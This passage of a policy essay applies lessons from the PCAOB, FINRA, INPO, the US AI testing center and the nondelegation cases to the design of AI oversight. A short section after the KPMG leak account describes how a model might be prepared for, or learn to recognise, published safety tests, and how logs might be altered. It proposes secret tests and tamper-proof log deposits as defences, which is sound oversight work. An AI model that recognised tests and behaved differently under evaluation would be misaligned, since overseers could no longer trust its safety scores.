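| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
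| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Jha reports that the rate across all inspected firms fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025.

These rates describe only the audits that inspectors chose. All eight of KPMG's deficient audits in 2025 were among the 48 that inspectors picked by risk, and none was among the 12 picked at random. This is weak evidence that KPMG's ordinary audits were sound. If one in ten of them had been deficient, there would still have been a 28% chance (0.9 to the power of 12) of finding none in a random sample of 12. In 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in four of the 15 KPMG audits they had not picked by risk, about the same proportion as in the audits they had picked by risk.

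An AI body would also need both targeted and random samples. Testing the most dangerous-looking uses of a model finds more problems, but only a random sample shows how often its safeguards fail in general. The random sample would have to be larger than a dozen. If safeguards failed in one case in ten, a random sample of 100 would almost always include at least one failure.

### Whether inspection improves audits

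Inspectors produce the deficiency rates themselves, so the rates can't settle whether inspection makes audits better. Researchers have looked for outside measures instead.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used investors' reactions to earnings news to test whether public oversight of auditors made investors trust company accounts more. If investors trust a company's accounts, its share price should move more when it reports an unexpected profit or loss. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors got to that auditor, so the researchers could compare companies already under it with companies that were not. They found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news once public oversight began, and that trading in response to annual reports also increased.

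This is good evidence that oversight made accounts more credible, but investors can trust accounts that don't deserve it. The study also can't show whether the PCAOB's current inspections are as good as its early ones, because it covers the introduction of the regime, when inspection replaced peer review.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those in countries, including China, that did not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. These measures are indirect, since an auditor might issue more warnings to protect itself. The comparison also can't fully rule out other differences between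 the countries that affect audits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) uses the same international inspections and finds that more credible accounts make it easier for companies to raise money and invest.

Inspection may also work by driving out bad auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for public company audits between 2001 and 2008. They were worse than the small auditors that stayed by several measures, including compliance with PCAOB rules. After they left, their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the client might not survive. But Sarbanes-Oxley imposed many other costs at the same time, so inspection may not explain all the departures. The study also doesn't weigh better audits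 against the loss of competition. In AI, a small developer might leave the market because it couldn't afford the inspections, even if its models were safe.

Five or six frontier developers are too few to repeat these studies on. An AI body could still introduce inspection in stages, for example by checking safeguards against biological misuse a year before safeguards against cyberattacks, and have outsiders measure both from the start. This would delay checks on one of the risks by a year, and the body might reasonably decide that better evidence doesn't justify the delay.

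### KPMG and the stolen lists

Inspection works badly if a firm knows what the inspectors will examine. Inspection information began leaking to KPMG in May 2015, after the firm had done poorly in inspections. KPMG received the list of audits to be inspected in 2016 in March of that year, and another leak followed in early 2017.

The 2016 list was especially useful because it arrived while some of the listed audits were still within the 45 days that auditors then had, after issuing an opinion, to assemble their final working papers. KPMG staff revised some of those papers before the inspectors saw them.

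The regulators learned of the scheme from KPMG, not from their inspections. In February 2017 a partner was tipped off that inspectors would examine one of her audits. She reported the tip, and the firm informed the regulators. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and KPMG settled with the SEC for $50 million in June 2019.

The auditing standards were already public, and KPMG gained its advantage by learning which audits the inspectors had picked. An AI body could likewise publish its standards and keep its test cases secret. At present, a developer often doesn't need a leak to prepare for safety tests, because it runs many of them itself and others are public. It can also submit a version of its model for testing that has stricter filters than the one it sells.

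New questions can expose a published test score that overstates a model's safety. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in a published test but only 80% of new requests that experts have written to the same specification. Either the developer prepared the model for the published test or the model learned to recognize it, and the lower figure is the better guide to how the model will behave in use.

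Inspectors could also examine a random sample of a model's past conversations, with users' names removed. A developer can't rehearse conversations that have already happened, but it could alter the records, as KPMG's staff did with their working papers. So it should have to deposit a tamper-proof copy of its logs before it learns which conversations the inspectors want.

### FINRA and repeat offenders

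FINRA can expel firms as well as punish individual brokers, although in 2024 a federal appeals court limited its power to expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the case. FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, along with many customer complaints and settlements, in a free database called BrokerCheck.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow all registered US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, as did more than 15% at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of the advisers with a record were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

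About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work elsewhere in the industry within a year. In total, about 72% of offenders either kept their jobs or soon found new ones. Firms' discipline was less effective because other firms were willing to hire the advisers they dismissed.

The figures show that many people with bad records stayed in the business despite FINRA's penalties. But they count some settlements in which nobody proved wrongdoing, and a firm may settle a weak claim to save legal costs. They also don't show that industry funding made FINRA lenient, because there is no comparable group of brokers under a different regulator.

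Brokers could also have a complaint erased from their records through a process called expungement. A broker asks arbitrators in FINRA's dispute system to find that the complaint was false, clearly mistaken or about someone else, and a court must then confirm the decision. Customers who had already settled had little reason to attend the hearing, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side.

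In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) studied what happened after such requests. Brokers with an erased complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. This doesn't prove that any particular complaint was true, but as a group the erased complaints contained information that investors would have wanted. The finding also suggests that studies using BrokerCheck, including the one by Egan, Matvos and Seru, miss some misconduct.

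FINRA has since tightened its rules in both areas. Since 2022 it has been able to require firms with unusually bad disciplinary histories to set money aside, which gives them a reason not to hire repeat offenders. Since October 2023 arbitrators have had to agree unanimously before recommending expungement, brokers have had to meet deadlines for requesting it, and state regulators have been able to take part in the hearings. FINRA also now randomly picks three arbitrators with extra training to hear a broker's separate request to erase a complaint. These changes are sensible, but many records had already been erased before they took effect.

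The industry-funded FINRA is more open than the independent PCAOB. FINRA publishes brokers' names, which allowed researchers to identify repeat offenders. The PCAOB conceals which companies' audits were deficient, so outsiders can't easily check its findings against what later happened to those companies. An AI body should publish confirmed violations under the developer's name. The developer should be able to add a reply or get an error corrected, but the original entry should stay visible.

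### Signs that checking has gone soft

The PCAOB's latest results show how hard it is for an outsider to tell better compliance from weaker checking. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. Kramer puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 6,000, based on a calculation that an AI model performed and he checked. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, but concedes that any explanation is speculative because the process is secret.

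Some evidence supports a more innocent explanation, that audits improved. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported in September that early results were already improving, months before the board's new chairman took office. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deficiency rates also fell sharply at small US firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four. EY's rate has also changed sharply before, rising from 21.4% in 2021 to 46.3% in 2022, according to Brasseur (2024). Some of the improvement is probably real, but none of this explains its size.

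A regulator that sees such a large change should be able to explain it. In March 2025 the PCAOB published a staff study alongside the firms' improved 2024 results. It published no study with the even better results of August 2026. When a staff report followed in October, the chairman said the PCAOB was still working to identify the causes.

Late reports can be another sign. The Big Four's reports on the 2024 inspections were all dated the same day and came out together that March. Their reports on the 2025 inspections were dated up to nine weeks apart and came out more than four months later in the year. Kramer thinks this may mean some firms were contesting the inspectors' findings. New board members could explain a general delay, but they don't so easily explain why EY's report took two months longer than Deloitte's. The chairman and his chief of staff used to work at EY, and neither the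 PCAOB nor the SEC has said publicly whether they stood aside from decisions about the firm.

Advice from the industry's lawyers can show how strict a regulator is likely to be. One large law firm told clients in July 2026, in a memo Kramer quotes, that "there has never been a better time" to challenge PCAOB findings successfully. After the SEC replaced most of the board and cut its budget, JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* also predicted less harsh inspections and fewer enforcement actions. Lawyers have a financial interest in encouraging challenges, but they also have reason to judge the regulator accurately.

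The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the SEC and the PCAOB in 2025, down from 58 the year before, while penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million. The PCAOB brought 84% of its actions before its previous chair resigned on July 22. Better audits in 2025 are unlikely to explain the decline, because enforcement usually concerns work from earlier years, when deficiency rates were higher. Respondents outside the United States paid 93% of the penalties, so the large domestic firms faced little of the remaining enforcement.

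Changes in inspection methods need watching because they can reduce findings even when no one has ordered leniency. In August 2026 the PCAOB released staff proposals that the board had not adopted (PCAOB, 2026). According to Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026), firms that the staff rate as lower-risk could face smaller samples, and inspectors could rely partly on the firms' own testing. This would give inspectors more time for higher-risk firms. But if lenient inspections helped a firm earn its lower-risk rating, inspectors would then check it even less, and the mistake would be harder to discover.

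In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, the chairman also says he wants inspections to focus more on firms' quality control systems. That may get closer to the causes of bad audits. But current rules put criticisms of quality control in the private part of the inspection report, so the public could see fewer findings even if inspectors found just as many faults.

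Cuts to staff and budget are easier to see but are weaker evidence by themselves. The PCAOB set a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about 3% less than for 2026. It inspected 143 firms in 2025, down from 171 in 2024 (PCAOB 2025), but the number of audits it examined fell only slightly. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. That is a more specific warning, because the inspections are meant to protect investors, who are less organized than the audit firms.

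The founding law for an AI body could make most of these signs easier to interpret. It could require the body to publish the results of random tests separately from those of tests it chose by risk, so that a change in how it judges risk wouldn't be mistaken for a change in safety. It could also require the body to report how many findings its staff proposed, how many the board removed, and why. For the PCAOB, those figures would do much to show whether firms improved or inspections became weaker, but Sarbanes-Oxley keeps them confidential.

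## Keeping the public authority able and willing to step in

Better inspection figures help only if the oversight authority acts when they look wrong. Its readiness to act may also affect a private body that never gives it cause to, because the body has a reason to write firm rules if it expects to lose control of them otherwise. Douglas's "shotgun behind the door" rested on this idea, and economists have since worked out when it should succeed.

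### A model of regulation under threat

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a market with four players: agents such as brokers, their customers, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that serves the agents, and a government that serves the customers. An agent invests a customer's money, and only the agent sees the result, so it can report a good result as a bad one and keep the difference.

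To keep an agent honest, a regulator can investigate reports of bad results and fine agents who lied, or the customer can promise a success fee large enough that lying isn't worthwhile. The more often the regulator investigates, the smaller the fee has to be. Agents therefore want few investigations, and an SRO that serves them will conduct few. As DeMarzo and colleagues point out, this gives market power to agents who otherwise compete with one another.

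The government changes this result. The SRO first chooses what share of reports to investigate. The government sees that choice and decides whether to add its own investigations, which cost more because it has less information. Customers pay for all the investigations, so expensive government ones drive some customers away and the agents lose business. The SRO does better by investigating just enough that the government gains nothing by adding more. The government then never investigates, but the threat that it might raises the level of enforcement.

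Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, calculated the payoffs for an example in which an investigation costs the self-regulatory organization 10 units and the government 40.

| Share of bad reports the SRO investigates | Government's best response | Payoff to SRO / customers with that response | Payoff to SRO / customers with no government |
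|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Investigate 67% | 8 / 6 | 10 / 1 |
| 32% | Investigate another 32% | 10 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| 67% | Do nothing | 11 / 13 | 11 / 13 |

With no government involved, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates 32% of reports and receives a payoff of 17. Under the threat of government intervention, its best choice is to investigate 67%, which reduces its payoff to 11 and raises the customers' payoff from 7 to 13.

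Van Koten and Ortmann then had 168 people in Prague play versions of this game for ten rounds. In the last rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the choices that theory predicts, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. People in the government's role almost always responded in their own best interest by the end. Those playing the SRO had more trouble, because they had to foresee that response. The experiment supports the reasoning in the model, but the players could see every payoff, and those in the government's role, unlike most officials, earned more money by doing what was best for customers.

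The result depends in particular on three assumptions: that the government wants more enforcement than the SRO would provide by itself, that it can see what the SRO does, and that its intervention would hurt the SRO's members.

van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, examines what happens if the government can't see what the SRO does until afterwards. The SRO can then announce a strict policy and carry out a lax one. It wants less enforcement in total than the government does, so it cuts its own investigations, and the government makes up the difference. This continues until the SRO investigates nothing and the government does everything at a higher cost. Laboratory experiments again supported the prediction. The remedy van Koten suggests is fairly light: the government checks that the SRO does what it announced, and penalizes it if not.

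An AI standards body could create the same problem by announcing that it will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and then running only a few shallow tests. An oversight authority that reviewed only the text of the body's standards would not notice.

### How a weak authority gets a weak standard

A simplified illustration, separate from DeMarzo and colleagues' model, shows why the authority's abilities matter even if it never acts. Suppose the private body picks a strictness s between 0 and 1, and the harm that remains is 100(1 − s). The authority can remove a share e of that harm at a cost of K, so it steps in if

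100e(1 − s) > K.

Assume that the body knows e and K, and that its members want the laxest standard that keeps the authority out. The body then picks the point at which the gain from stepping in just equals the cost:

s = 1 − K/(100e).

| Share of harm the authority can remove (e) | Cost of stepping in (K) | Strictness the body picks (s) | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 25 |
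| 0.8 | 60 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

From the first row to the second, the cost of stepping in rises from 20 to 60 and the remaining harm triples, although the authority stays out in both cases. In the last row, stepping in would never be worth the cost, so the body can ignore the threat.

K includes lawsuits, staff time and political trouble as well as money. Willingness matters in the same way as ability. An authority that gives the harm half its true weight would see half the gain from acting. With e = 0.8 and K = 20, the body could then lower s from 0.75 to 0.5.

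The payoffs Van Koten and Ortmann calculated from the full model move in the same direction. When they raised the cost of a government investigation from 20 to 55, the share of reports the SRO had to investigate to keep the government out fell from 67% to 54% in one version and from 94% to 85% in another.

A real private body would have to guess at e and K, and might write a stricter standard as a precaution. Some of its members may also care about safety for its own sake. But the illustration helps explain why reforms often follow disasters. An accident makes inaction politically riskier, so the public authority has less to lose on balance by stepping in, as happened in auditing after Enron collapsed. By then, the accident has already done harm that a credible threat of intervention could have prevented.

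If the SEC rarely rewrites FINRA's rules, the threat of intervention may be working, or the SEC may not be paying attention. Counting interventions can't show which explanation is right, so it is more useful to ask what the public authority knows and what it could do.

### What the SEC knows about FINRA

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires GAO to report every three years on the SEC's oversight of FINRA. The act lists ten areas for GAO to consider, including conflicts of interest, executive pay and jobs that former FINRA employees take at firms FINRA regulates.

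GAO's first report, in 2012, found that the SEC had conducted "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*. This was a serious gap, since poor governance had allowed market makers to capture FINRA's predecessor in the 1990s. Mondaq's *GAO Reviews SEC Oversight of FINRA* reports that the SEC's examinations had covered all ten areas by 2018. The regular outside reviews probably helped bring about this wider coverage.

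The SEC has a good way to check whether FINRA does what it claims. It examines some brokers itself, and if it finds a problem FINRA should have caught, it can review FINRA's examination of the same firm. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) counts 69 reviews of FINRA in fiscal years 2018–2020, 45 of which each concerned a single FINRA examination. Van Koten recommends a similar check.

However, the SEC had weak measures of whether these reviews achieved anything. The responsible unit's objectives were mostly to complete activities, such as meeting with FINRA and carrying out its yearly plan. GAO concluded that the unit's performance measures fell short of leading practice. A former FINRA enforcement official said in InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* that the oversight seemed "a little loose", but she didn't think GAO's report pointed to a gap in FINRA's examinations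 of brokers.

In 2022, the SEC adopted new performance measures for its oversight of FINRA. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) reports that the SEC met two of its three goals for fiscal 2023. FINRA agreed to correct the target share of the more significant findings, and the target share of reviews chosen by risk produced such findings. The SEC could not assess the third goal, on how quickly FINRA made corrections, because none of that year's findings was serious enough to count.

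The first goal has a weakness, since the SEC could meet it by raising only points that FINRA would readily accept. The lack of serious findings is ambiguous in the same way as a low deficiency rate at the PCAOB. Outsiders can't resolve the ambiguity, because the SEC classed its findings as sensitive and GAO left them out of the public report. An AI law could require the oversight authority to publish its findings about the private body after a fixed delay, say two years, removing only details that would help an attacker.

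The SEC's capacity to oversee FINRA is less certain than it was. Officials told GAO that limited resources helped determine how many reviews they conducted. About 18% of the SEC's employees then left in fiscal 2025, most of them with an incentive to leave voluntarily, according to a GAO overview in Goodwin's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For 2025*. If the unit that oversees FINRA lost staff at a similar rate, it will probably conduct fewer or shallower reviews.

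### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body with a reputation for being stricter than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. US utilities created INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to police safety at their own plants, and every utility with a nuclear plant is a member. NRC chair Ho Nieh describes INPO's assessments as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

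In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes in detail how the industry changed after the accident and considers self-regulation a surprising success. He calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation", which relies on a shared industrial morality. E&E News notes that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since. But the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, so the safety record can't show how much INPO contributed.

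The case fits DeMarzo and colleagues' model in one respect, because utilities had a powerful regulator they wanted to keep from stepping in. But they also had a reason to be strict that is missing from the model. Its agents all gain from lax enforcement, while a nuclear utility can lose a great deal from another utility's carelessness, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The commentator Jack Devanney gives more weight to a financial reason. He argues that the Price-Anderson Act in effect made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a scathing critic of the NRC and his blog is not a careful study of INPO, but his explanation is plausible and would hold even with a weak regulator.

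Events may soon help distinguish between these explanations. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* summarizes a February 2026 discussion whose participants thought that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. If INPO's inspections stay as demanding under a weaker NRC, that would suggest shared liability and reputation matter more than the threat of the NRC stepping in.

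Several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, according to SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, which summarizes the E&E News story. In ANS's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Place, an INPO official, says a fair number of new entrants already belong to INPO's supplier program, but that INPO has had little communication with some reactor vendors, many of them working on microreactors. Voluntary membership worked for utilities that already had plants to lose, but a start-up with no operating reactor has less at stake. An AI body should therefore not rely on newcomers choosing to join.

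Unlike the utilities, AI developers compete for the same customers, and one may gain business when another has an accident. A law that made all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe above some amount could give each a stronger reason to want the others inspected. But it would also give the largest developers a new excuse to keep small ones out of the market.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

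The PCAOB's recent history tests the assumption that the public authority wants stricter enforcement than the body it supervises. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC. Supporters thought the SEC could do the work without a separate organization. Opponents feared losing experienced inspectors and the agreements that let the PCAOB inspect auditors abroad. In June the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision broke Senate rules for budget bills, and Congress left it out of the final law. Because the provision failed on procedure, the PCAOB had reason to expect another attempt.

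The PCAOB's chair resigned that July. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other members, leaving only one previous member on the board. Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026) records that Logothetis spent forty years at EY and retired in 2019. That was long enough ago to satisfy the five-year limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, expected the new board to bring "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors".

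A week earlier the SEC had approved a smaller PCAOB budget for 2026. The budget cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). The support fee fell by 18.4%, about twice the percentage cut in the budget. Atkins argued that the fee "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers, and that control of the budget is a crucial check on a board with so much authority over audit firms. He also said a smaller budget was compatible with effective regulation. It is fair to ask whether a regulator is worth its cost, especially when the people who pay for it don't vote on its budget.

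The new board has also reopened a major standard. QC 1000, which the PCAOB adopted in 2024, sets out how audit firms must control the quality of their work. The PCAOB had already delayed it when Logothetis directed staff to seek more comments, including on which requirements might be unnecessary. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, he wants firms' systems to reflect their particular risks and the standard to be closer to its international equivalent. The delay kept the profession's interim quality-control standards in force longer.

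Some of the changes have made the PCAOB more open. For the first time, it sought public comment on its agendas for standards, research and rules, and it then updated them (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). But it has also lost experience. Its chief auditor was due to leave in July 2026 after 17 years there (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor Barbara Vanich to depart*).

The SEC may be building up its own enforcement against auditors. In March 2026 it advertised jobs in a new group that would investigate breaches of auditing standards. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, noted that the law keeps PCAOB cases confidential until they end, so firms try to "slow roll" them and put off disclosure for years. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer, though the SEC has not announced this. A well-staffed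 SEC group could make cases public sooner and would make the SEC a more credible backstop. But if the SEC lost interest, a PCAOB without strong enforcement of its own could do little to make up for it.

Critics base their case on these changes combined with falling enforcement, the planned closure of the investor advocate's office and Kramer's suspicion that officials removed inspection findings. They argue that the SEC is using its supervision to ease pressure on auditors in ways that harm investors. The SEC sees itself as removing unnecessary costs from a regulator that had become too burdensome. The inspection results so far can't show which view is right.

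DeMarzo and colleagues' reasoning no longer applies if the authority wants less enforcement than the private body. The private body may then enforce less strictly to protect its independence, because strictness invites intervention. FASB faced similar pressure when politicians threatened to override its standards. The SEC controls the PCAOB's budget and membership, so it can restrain a strict board as well as correct a lax one.

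An AI law can reduce this danger by dividing the power to appoint board members, as the auditors' Public Oversight Board recommended. If several institutions each appointed some members of an AI board, one agency could not replace most of it in a month. However, a president with the power to remove the heads of all those institutions could still get around the rule.

### The government's AI testing center

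The US government already has a small body that tests frontier models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and has no power to compel developers to do anything.

The center receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says this is about one-eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead says the UK body receives almost six times as much money and employs more than three times as many people. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a skilled AI engineer, the center's whole budget would pay for ten engineers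 and no computing. Government salaries are lower, so the center can employ more people, but it has to persuade them to accept less than companies would pay.

Members of both parties want to increase CAISI's budget. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed the larger sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in July 2026 that it could use more resources and suggested recruiting experts for temporary "tours of duty". These experts would bring current knowledge, but those who expect to return to a developer would need the same restrictions on job moves that an AI body's own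 staff would face.

The center's technical ability is better than its budget suggests. Transformer reports that it is still testing frontier models and that its technical staff is widely considered among the strongest in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This comparison is rough, because developers may not publish everything that government testers report to them.

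Some new testing capacity comes from outside the center. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened an evaluation platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the center. Such partnerships allow more testing on a small budget, but Meta, itself an AI developer, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025. A public authority should be able to check a contractor's tests before relying on them.

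The center's willingness and freedom to act are in more doubt than its technical skill. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and by November the center still had no permanent head. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics fear the arrangement will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

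The administration's dealings with Anthropic show how little influence the center's work can have. The administration imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models, and the center seems to have tested one of them only days before. Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among officials and business leaders close to the president. In the simplified illustration's terms, the center might know a great deal about a harm and still have a low e, because it can't require anyone to reduce that harm. The SEC has strong legal powers but little experience testing AI models. An oversight authority for frontier AI would need both legal powers and testing experience.

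### Making intervention cheaper and more likely

An authority will find it hard to step in if it has to write a rule from scratch during a dispute. It could make this easier by drafting default standards in advance, starting with the most severe risks, and updating them every year. If the AI body then missed a deadline or submitted a weak draft, the authority could publish its default for comment within days.

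The public authority could check the private body's inspections without repeating them all. Suppose the body runs 100 safety tests a year and does 20 of them badly. If the authority repeats ten tests, picked at random and without notice, and can recognize which were done badly, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

To make the authority more willing to step in, the law could give it 60 days after certain events, such as a missed deadline or a failed repeat test, to act or publish its reasons for not acting. Officials could still choose to do nothing, but they would have to defend that choice before an accident instead of after one. GAO could review those decisions every three years, as it does for the SEC and FINRA.

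The levy on computing could pay for the authority as well as the private body. Adding Obernolte's $100 million would raise the rate from 0.05% to about 0.064%. The founding law should protect both budgets from yearly cuts.

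## Staying within the law in the United States

Giving a public authority the power to intervene is good design, and in the United States it is also a legal requirement. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, and courts have struck down laws that gave either power to a private body without enough supervision. A law creating a private standard-setter for AI must also specify who may appoint and dismiss its leaders, and how far competing developers may cooperate.

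### Two coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine grew out of two attempts by Congress to regulate coal mining. Under a 1935 law, producers of two-thirds of the country's coal could agree with the miners' representatives on maximum working hours, and the agreement bound the other producers without needing a public official's approval. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the law, partly because it let some companies regulate others whose interests were often opposed to theirs.

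Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers could now propose minimum prices, but a federal commission decided whether to approve, reject or change each proposal. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, stated the test that courts now draw from these cases. A private body can exercise public powers only as the subordinate of a government agency that supervises its work and keeps the discretion to approve, disapprove or modify it.

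The Supreme Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who lack it, and a private administrator prepares the financial projections used to set each company's share. The Court upheld this arrangement because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appointed the administrator's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures. The Court described the administrator as "just doing arithmetic". An AI body that decided which safeguards a model needs would be making policy, so the ruling gives it only limited protection from legal challenge.

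### Who has the last word on horseracing rules

Horseracing provides the fullest modern test of the doctrine. In 2020, after several scandals, Congress replaced varying state rules on doping and racetrack safety with a national system. It chose a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), to run the system under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). HISA wrote the rules, and the FTC had to approve any that were consistent with the 2020 Act.

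The FTC could not reject one of HISA's rules merely because it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question HISA's views. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this limit made the FTC subordinate to HISA, a private body, and declared the Act unconstitutional.

Congress quickly amended the Act to let the FTC change HISA's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. According to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons, all three appeals courts that have considered the amended Act accept HISA's role in writing rules. Horse owners and trainers argued that HISA was still in charge because it drafted every rule. The Fifth Circuit replied that the problem had been the FTC's inability to second-guess the rules, not who proposed them.

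These cases add a legal reason to let an AI supervisor amend standards. They don't show that FERC's weaker power to approve and remand is unlawful, since FERC can reject a standard on public-interest grounds and the FTC originally could not. But a law that let the supervisor amend standards would avoid the argument over whether the power to approve and remand is enough.

Missed deadlines raise a harder legal question. An AI law could let a rule that adds a safeguard take effect if the supervisor misses its deadline, as most FINRA rules do. Thomas reads the doctrine as forbidding any rule to take effect without government approval. The Supreme Court may be less strict, since in 2025 it stressed that the FCC had "a chance to review" the administrator's figures. A legally safer design would bring the supervisor's own default standard into force after a missed deadline, because a public authority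 would already have approved that text.

HISA first based its fees partly on prize money, and Churchill Downs, the racetrack company, sued after receiving a bill of about $2 million. In April 2026 a federal district court found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", as FBT Gibbons reports. HISA now bases its fees on the number of race starts. A levy on computing would be easier to defend if Congress put the formula in the statute, or at least required published reasons for it.

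### Private investigators and public power

The appeals courts still disagree about enforcement. HISA can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue for court orders. In doping cases, it acts through another private organization, whose investigators search property. In one case, they found two buckets of a banned substance in a veterinarian's trailer two weeks after the ban took effect. He had bought it long before and had not tried to use it on a horse, but he still received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

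The Fifth Circuit held in 2024, and again in June 2026, that these enforcement powers are unconstitutional. The FTC can review a penalty, but only after private investigators have demanded records, searched property and charged someone. The penalty usually applies during the appeal, and a person who settles may never reach the FTC. The FTC has no role when HISA sues for an injunction. The court compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns stop and ticket speeding drivers. The enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law, even if the mayor might cancel some tickets later.

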